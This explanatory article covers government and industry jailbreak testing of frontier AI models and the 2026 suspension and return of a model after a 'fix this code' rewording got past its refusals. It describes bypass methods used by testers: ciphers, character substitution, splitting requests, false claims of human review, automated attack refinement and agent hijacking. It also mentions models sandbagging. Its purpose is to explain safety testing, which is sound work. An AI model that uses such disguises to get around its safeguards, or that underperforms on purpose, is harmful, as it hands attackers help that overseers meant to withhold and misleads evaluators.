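# Jailbreaking frontier AI models as a government test of cyber capability

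## Safeguarded models, jailbreaks and the government bodies that test them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Several of these models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them, a skill wanted by both people who defend computer systems and people who break into them. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

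Company researchers and independent specialists look for jailbreaks, as do two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Testers, developers and officials disagree about whether a successful jailbreak reveals a dangerous capability or only a failure to refuse.

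### One model, several releases

Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers that determines how the system responds to a text. Customers use that model together with whatever the developer has put around it, so one model can reach users in several forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two such forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model and were both released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work.

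Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better than every other model of the time, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Anthropic used "capabilities" there to mean what a user can get out of the product. Evaluators usually use the word to mean what a model can do when nothing blocks it and it has good tools, good prompts and enough computing budget. In that sense Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capability, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 matters to the extent that it lets users get from Fable 5 what they could get from Mythos 5.

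The safeguards come in layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Outside the model, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen what users send and what the model produces, and block whatever they flag as harmful. When this happens in the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic released in July 2026, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. Access limits determine who can use which version, as with Mythos 5. The developer also monitors past conversations for patterns of misuse and can close the accounts responsible. Anthropic claims that the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse, but not that any one layer is perfect.

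Anthropic deliberately set the cut-off for Fable 5's classifiers so that they would catch many harmless requests. The classifiers allow clearly benign requests. They block clearly dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which a defender may need as much as an attacker does. They also block requests that are probably benign but carry a small chance of harm, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find the extra refusals frustrating. A refusal from Fable 5 is therefore rather weak evidence that the request was dangerous.

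Testers often need the model without these layers. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to assist without refusing. It has to be a separate version because refusal training is in the model's weights, which switching off the classifiers does not change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, noted in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (May 2026) that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They also used the helpful-only versions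 to benchmark capability and to score harmful outputs precisely.

### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and elicitation

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one unblocks only a specific behaviour. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which elicits behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour, but not the behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop. It considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying and says narrow harmful ones are typically of low to moderate severity, because an attacker can do less with them. These categories are Anthropic's own, and whether a jailbreak counts as minor depends on where the company thinks real harm begins. Anthropic also concedes that probably no model can ever be fully robust to jailbreaks, so it is not very surprising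 when someone finds one.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Reuters reporters Rozen and Godoy described it in May 2026 as simulating the behaviour of malicious actors. A red team testing an AI model's safeguards tries to get harmful help from the model, using any method a real attacker might use, and usually tells the developer what worked.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Testers improve the prompts, supply tools that a human specialist would have, and let the model work for longer, which uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

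Red-teaming and elicitation can look alike, since both may involve a person trying one prompt after another, but doing them badly leads to opposite errors. If a red team gives up too early, the safeguards look stronger than they are. Poor elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what the model can do, so they may report that it cannot do something a more patient attacker would get it to do.

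### Vulnerabilities, exploits and CVEs

Cyber testing also uses some terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the software's makers did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same one.

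Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, illustrates all of these. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. To check that the connection was still open, a visitor's computer could send the server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The server did not compare the stated length with the real one. A visitor who sent a single letter and claimed it was thousands of letters long would receive the letter, followed by thousands of characters from the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords. The missing comparison was the vulnerability. A small program that sent a message with a false length and saved the reply was an exploit. The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2014-0160, and engineers repaired it in 2014 by adding the comparison.

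The same case shows why it is hard for a classifier to separate legitimate cyber requests from harmful ones. An engineer who repairs a flaw has to find it first, and often writes a demonstration exploit to prove that it is real. An attacker does much the same work up to that point.

### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of NIST, the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave it access to new models before and after public release so that it could assess their capabilities and risks and develop ways to reduce those risks, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced plans to turn the institute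 into CAISI, still within NIST, according to NIST (2025). In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and NIST disclosed that the two older ones had been renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

By October 2026 the body had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name fits that order. The body was still called CAISI during the tests of 2025 and the events of June 2026.

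The agreements are voluntary. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include writing guidelines, making agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not licensing models or forbidding their release. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (November 2026) that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings.

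In October 2026, the centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly issued voluntary practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, ExecutiveGov reported. But such guidance is different from test results. The rules for federal testing are also hard to inspect. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month. People outside government often have only the developer's account of a test.

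The British counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced models before their release. That April it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly and share findings and access, and by the end of the year the two had jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. It added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

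Both bodies measure what a model can do and test how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI's collaboration with Microsoft covers these as separate items. UK AISI measured the capability of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, by running it through hacking exercises and simulated multi-step attacks. Refusals interfere with such measurements because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Tests of safeguards need the safeguards switched on. In February 2026 UK AISI presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That result concerns the defences, since such a technique can work even on a model that is bad at hacking.

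### What government testers found in 2025

On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found. Anthropic, which credits the two bodies jointly, described flaws in its Constitutional Classifiers, which it used to detect and block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past the classifiers by disguising harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters, breaking them into pieces that looked innocent in context, and planting false statements, for example that a person had already reviewed the exchange. They also built a system that refined attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic patched some of these flaws. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that technique but left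 the underlying weakness in place.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that takes over an AI agent's behaviour, and the whole chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The victim would have been the product's own user, so CAISI had found a security flaw in a product more than a way to get a model to help attack someone else.

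UK AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to the kind of jailbreaking at issue in the Fable 5 dispute, although it concerned biology. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then tried again after OpenAI strengthened them. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before completing the attack.

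The testers had help that no criminal would have. Anthropic showed them the classifiers' scores and gave them documents on how the safeguards worked. OpenAI let UK AISI see the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off the system that bans accounts. The testers' success proves that the vulnerabilities existed, but it is a poor guide to how soon an outsider would have found them. Both accounts come from the companies whose products were being attacked, and NIST referred readers to the companies' posts for details in its own notice about the work. Neither post includes a measurement of how much a jailbroken model could help a hacker.

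That gap is at the centre of the argument over Fable 5. Suppose a model declines to look for flaws in a piece of code, a tester rewords the request, and the model then finds one. The safeguards have clearly let that wording through, but it is much less clear whether the model has done anything dangerous, or anything the tester could not have got from another model that never refused. This leaves open what testers measure when they get past a refusal.

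## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and withdrew it that Friday evening after the US government imposed export controls. The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws after it refused to look for them. Amazon has not published the report, so almost everything outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, from a security specialist who read it at Anthropic's request, and from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

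### The Amazon test

Anthropic had expected people to find jailbreaks. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. To catch people using narrower jailbreaks, the company kept customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admitted hurt its standing with customers.

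Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). That probably explains how its researchers could compare Fable 5 with a version that had fewer safeguards.

The most detailed public description of the test comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

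By her account, the researchers used open-source software with known flaws that had CVE numbers, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They first asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another line of Anthropic models, for a security review of the code, which Fable 5 declined to give. When they changed the request to "fix this code", Fable 5 responded with patches (code changes that remove a flaw), according to Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*. Finally, the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

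The researchers knew where the flaws were, so they could check whether a model had found them. A model may remember the known flaws from public discussions in its training data, and the planted flaws guard against this. But finding flaws in such code is weak evidence that Fable 5 would find an unknown flaw in heavily scrutinised software, the ability that had made Mythos alarming.

Kahn points out that a request to repair code can still help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anyone who read the patch for Heartbleed, for example, would learn what the server had failed to check. A script to test that patch would send a short message with a false length and see whether the server still returned extra memory. The same script would retrieve that memory from an unpatched server. Moussouris answers that defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day,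 and she denies that the request was a bypass.

### Whether Fable 5 wrote an exploit

Anthropic first described the report in its June 12 statement, writing that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". When it described the report again on June 30, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability, a detail that neither its first statement nor Moussouris's post had mentioned.

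That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since a script that tests a patch usually has to trigger the flaw. But Moussouris writes that the researchers produced several scripts through a manual process, while Anthropic mentions a single demonstration and credits it to the model. Fable 5 may have written a first version that the researchers finished, or these may be separate outputs. Neither account refers to the other, and only the unpublished report could settle the question. Anthropic's phrase "previously known" is also hard to reconcile with Moussouris's account of flaws that the researchers had planted in new code.

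Whether Fable 5 or people wrote the exploit matters because Anthropic's rules treat the two cases differently. After the model's return, Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's classifiers are and are not supposed to block. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find counts as low-risk, although the classifiers still block many such requests. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and the classifiers are meant to stop the automatic generation of exploits. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit by itself, the safeguards let through output they were meant to stop, but if people assembled the exploit from patches, the model had only repaired code. Anthropic nevertheless classes the episode as a borderline case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work", mainly because weaker models could do the same.

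### From Amazon to the White House

Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found, according to Herrera and Nolan, although Kahn had written a few days earlier that the time of the first contact was unclear. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration on Thursday, June 11. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models.

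Politico's source gave a different account, saying that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback on the model, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. In the other account, the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. Amazon has not said which account is correct. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on possible security risks and that it does not share the details. It is also unclear why Amazon tested the model.

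On Friday, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide what to do. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico they first heard he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first contacted Amodei around noon, he joined them about 75 minutes later, and Anthropic had offered other executives in the meantime. Amodei took part in three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that they had misunderstood the problem, and that the bypass was narrow and far from a full jailbreak.

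The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to avoid the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, and that the government had never before told it of a national security threat.

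The times these people give are compatible. If Amodei joined the talks at about 1:15 p.m., about four hours passed before the order arrived, enough time for both hours of persuasion and a 90-minute ultimatum. But Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, and the one it eventually built appeared 18 days later. By the time of the ultimatum, Anthropic probably could no longer fix the model instead of withdrawing it.

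### The directive and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Bloomberg saw a copy and described its terms in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published by The Straits Times. The letter required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controlling.

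The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

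Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it still had to guess at part of the charge it was answering.

### The government's reasons

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Sacks's posts and anonymous officials. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, according to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* in Tom's Hardware. Nolan reported that another official said other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

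On this reasoning, it matters little how simple the flaws in the Amazon report were, because if one rewording got past the safeguards, another might give users the abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says the Amazon report convinced the administration that such jailbreaks were imminent. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Politico wrote that officials felt they had "proof" and that Amodei's arguments did not move them. None of these accounts includes evidence that Amazon's technique, or any variation on it, had unlocked abilities particular to Mythos.

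The administration had also lost confidence in how Anthropic was sharing Mythos. Two White House officials described the dispute to the Washington Post, in an article that The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, but the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. The two officials said that Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency then wanted export controls, but others in the administration urged caution. When Amazon's warning arrived, officials saw it as the latest in a series of lapses.

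A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, telling the Post that the company had not withheld the name of any partner and had quickly cut off the Korean firm. News reports suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said the first threat of export controls came a couple of weeks before the order, but the person close to Anthropic told the Post that it came on June 12 itself.

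The dispute over access may explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 offered little to organisations that already had Mythos 5, but concern about who those organisations were would be a reason to control both models.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. It may have been the Korean company under another description, but nothing in his report confirms this. With access to Mythos, the Chinese government could try to copy it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

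Some later coverage overstated the link between the suspicion and the jailbreak. Nolan, summarizing Albergotti's Semafor article, wrote that the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti did not make that claim. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company prohibits access to its products from inside China, but did not deny that any such access had taken place. If the spokesperson is right, the suspicion may have influenced officials, but Anthropic had no chance to answer it before the order.

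Personal and political hostility was part of the background. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

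According to Kahn, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The source also suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting her. She is well qualified to review such a report, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and formerly served on a federal board that reviewed major cyber incidents. But she was not neutral, because Anthropic had picked her and she publicly campaigned for the government to lift the controls.

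### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

Anthropic's main technical defence, made on June 12, was that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the level of capability shown in the report. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic studied the report with the government, Amazon and other partners, and on June 30 it published the results of its own tests.

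Anthropic reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It named its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the one demonstration of an exploit, every model it tested succeeded:

- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.7

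Haiku 4.5 is the most telling example on the list because it is much smaller than Fable 5. If it could write the same exploit, that exploit was poor evidence that Fable 5 had an exceptional ability to hack.

These results are less convincing because Anthropic's announcement did not describe the prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of human help each model received. It also does not make clear whether the smaller models found the flaws themselves or only wrote exploits for flaws that someone had already pointed out, which is much easier. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in the results. Still, anyone with the Amazon report could rerun the tests on several of these models, including two from a competitor, so Amazon or the government could have exposed a false claim fairly easily.

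The tests do not fully resolve the officials' worry either. They cover the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, which weaker models could also find. They do not show what Fable 5 would have produced if someone had used the same wording on much harder code, where its underlying model was supposed to outperform all others.

### The talks and the lifting of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. One official described the conditions more loosely to the Washington Post, saying that Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received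 Mythos and strengthen Fable 5's protection against jailbreaks.

Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions. Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the National Security Agency also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One of its sources thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally involve.

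The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Lutnick also credited the talks with "significant progress" and noted Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for assessing the security of AI models. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic initially restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and continued to negotiate over its other partners.

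Lutnick announced the decision on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. He did not repeat or withdraw the claim that the jailbreak had been dangerous.

### The new classifier

Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. The classifier targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and Anthropic claims that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit implied by Anthropic's claim. Anthropic wrote that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

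The figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it or say how far testers had varied the wording, so readers can infer little from it about new requests that an attacker might invent. The underlying model has not changed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in the report and that the classifier only intercepts the request.

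Intercepted requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Someone who repeated Amazon's test might therefore still get the answers from this older model, unless its own safeguards blocked them. The new classifier makes more sense as protection against the same trick being used on harder code, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

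Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Some increase was likely, because Amazon had used a request to fix code, and Anthropic's own list treats fixing simple or known flaws as benign. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking that technique, but the extra false alarms support her prediction about defenders.

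Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It did not describe the tests or say when the researchers reached this view. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed by asking Fable 5 to fix some code.

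## What a successful jailbreak measures: capability, refusal or safeguard strength

CAISI's praise for the safeguards is compatible with Amazon's success in getting past them, because "jailbreak" covers different kinds of results. A tester who gets past a refusal may learn something about what the model can do, how hard its safeguards are to beat, or what an attacker would gain, but each of these needs its own measurement.

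### Three success rates

Suppose testers have a fixed set of hacking tasks, such as finding the flaw in each of 100 programs, and a clear rule for deciding whether a task is complete. They can then measure three success rates on the same tasks:

- C, for capability, is the model's success rate with no safeguards and good elicitation.
- J, for jailbreak, is the model's success rate through its safeguards, for a stated attack and a stated amount of effort.
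- B, for baseline, is the best success rate of the tools that people can use without bypassing anything, including other AI models and ordinary security software.

J is evidence for a lower bound on C. A jailbreak changes what the model agrees to do, or what the classifiers detect, but it does not make the model better at hacking. If a model completes 40 tasks through its safeguards, it should complete at least about 40 without them. This holds only if the model did the work itself, which is uncertain for the test scripts in the Amazon report because the researchers took several manual steps. It also assumes that the testers who measured C worked as hard to elicit the model's capability as the jailbreakers did. If J came out well above C, the testers would most likely have underestimated C.

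If a model completes none of the tasks under a jailbreak (J = 0), testers can't infer its capability (C). It may be unable to do any of them, or it may be able to do all of them and have refused every time. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of a coding model. The largest refused every request but did best once the refusals were gone, while the smallest rarely refused and did worst.

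A score of zero harmful answers can mislead even as a measure of refusal. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models. None gave a harmful answer when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. The researchers then followed other likely continuations of the same prompts and added up the probability of those that an automated judge considered harmful. The total was about 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral 7B.

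The order changed when the researchers placed the same requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the most harmful result for each request. The two Qwen models rose to about 91% and Mistral to 78%, so the models that looked safest when asked directly became the most exposed. A score of zero with one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the score with another. The judge looked for harmful content but did not check whether the advice would work, so these percentages reflect what the models were likely to say rather than their skill.

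The difference J − B is the uplift, or what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula. It takes the share of malicious tasks an attacker completes with a strong, safeguarded model and subtracts the share a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. B is a stricter baseline because it takes the best tool available, which may be much better than a weak model.

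Brown and colleagues found that existing tests were badly suited to measuring uplift. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of one leading set of misuse questions without refusing, so those questions could not test the safeguards. On another set, most weak models scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak, which left little for a stronger model to add. The researchers decided that a useful task must be too hard for weak models (low B), refused by the safeguarded model before any attack (low J), and possible for a helpful-only model (high C).

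About 1% of their 4,800 candidate questions met all these conditions, leaving 50 on biology and others on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and about 51% under the most effective attack. That is a large gain, but the researchers had kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, so the baseline was low by design. The Amazon researchers' tasks had the opposite effect because, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same flaws. J − B was therefore likely to be small however well the jailbreak worked.

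### A worked example

In this invented example, testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. It completes 70 with no safeguards and 40 through a jailbreak. The best tool available without a bypass completes 38. So C = 70%, J = 40% and B = 38%.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| J | 40% | What the jailbreak got from the model |
| C − J | 30 points | What the safeguards still withheld |
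| J − B | 2 points | What the jailbreak added to existing tools |
| C − B | 32 points | What a perfect jailbreak could add |

An official who wanted to restrict the model could report that the jailbreak unlocked 40 hacking tasks, more than half of those the model could do, and that a better jailbreak might put an attacker 32 points ahead of existing tools. The model's developer could reply that this jailbreak put an attacker only two points ahead, and that the safeguards still withheld 30 tasks. Both would be quoting the same test accurately, but the 32-point lead is what an attacker might gain if the safeguards failed completely.

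With only 100 tasks, the two-point gain could easily be chance. An attacker's gain also depends on which tasks each tool completed. If the jailbroken model completed the same 38 tasks as the existing tool plus two more, an attacker would gain two tasks. But if only 25 of its 40 successes were among those 38, an attacker who used both could complete 53 tasks, 15 more than with the existing tool alone. Testers should therefore publish results for each task as well as the two averages.

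B also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, the model would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same output would add nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The baseline depends on the attacker too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it removes a real obstacle that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. A beginner who cannot operate a professional scanner has a lower B than an expert who can. A jailbreak that adds two points for the expert might add far more for the beginner, if the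 beginner could use the output.

Only parts of this calculation are public for Fable 5. Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggest that B equalled J for the flaws in the Amazon report. Nobody has published a value of J for harder tasks on which B is low.

### Why a model fails a task

A model that fails a task may have refused it, been unable to do it, or deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusal lowers J but not C, while inability lowers both. Sandbagging can make C look too low, because the model holds back even when no safeguard stops it. UK AISI has confirmed that models can sandbag when told to. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had not caught a model doing so without such an instruction.

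A successful jailbreak can show that a model is able to do a particular task. If a model declines to review some code but finds the flaw when the request is reworded, it was able to find that flaw all along. A failed jailbreak is much harder to interpret, because the attack may have been too weak to get past the safeguards, or it may have got past them but the model lacked the skill.

A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task, so that it fails a difficult task even though it has stopped refusing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Once an attack works, the jailbroken model's performance is therefore likely to be a closer guide to its underlying capability for the strongest models.

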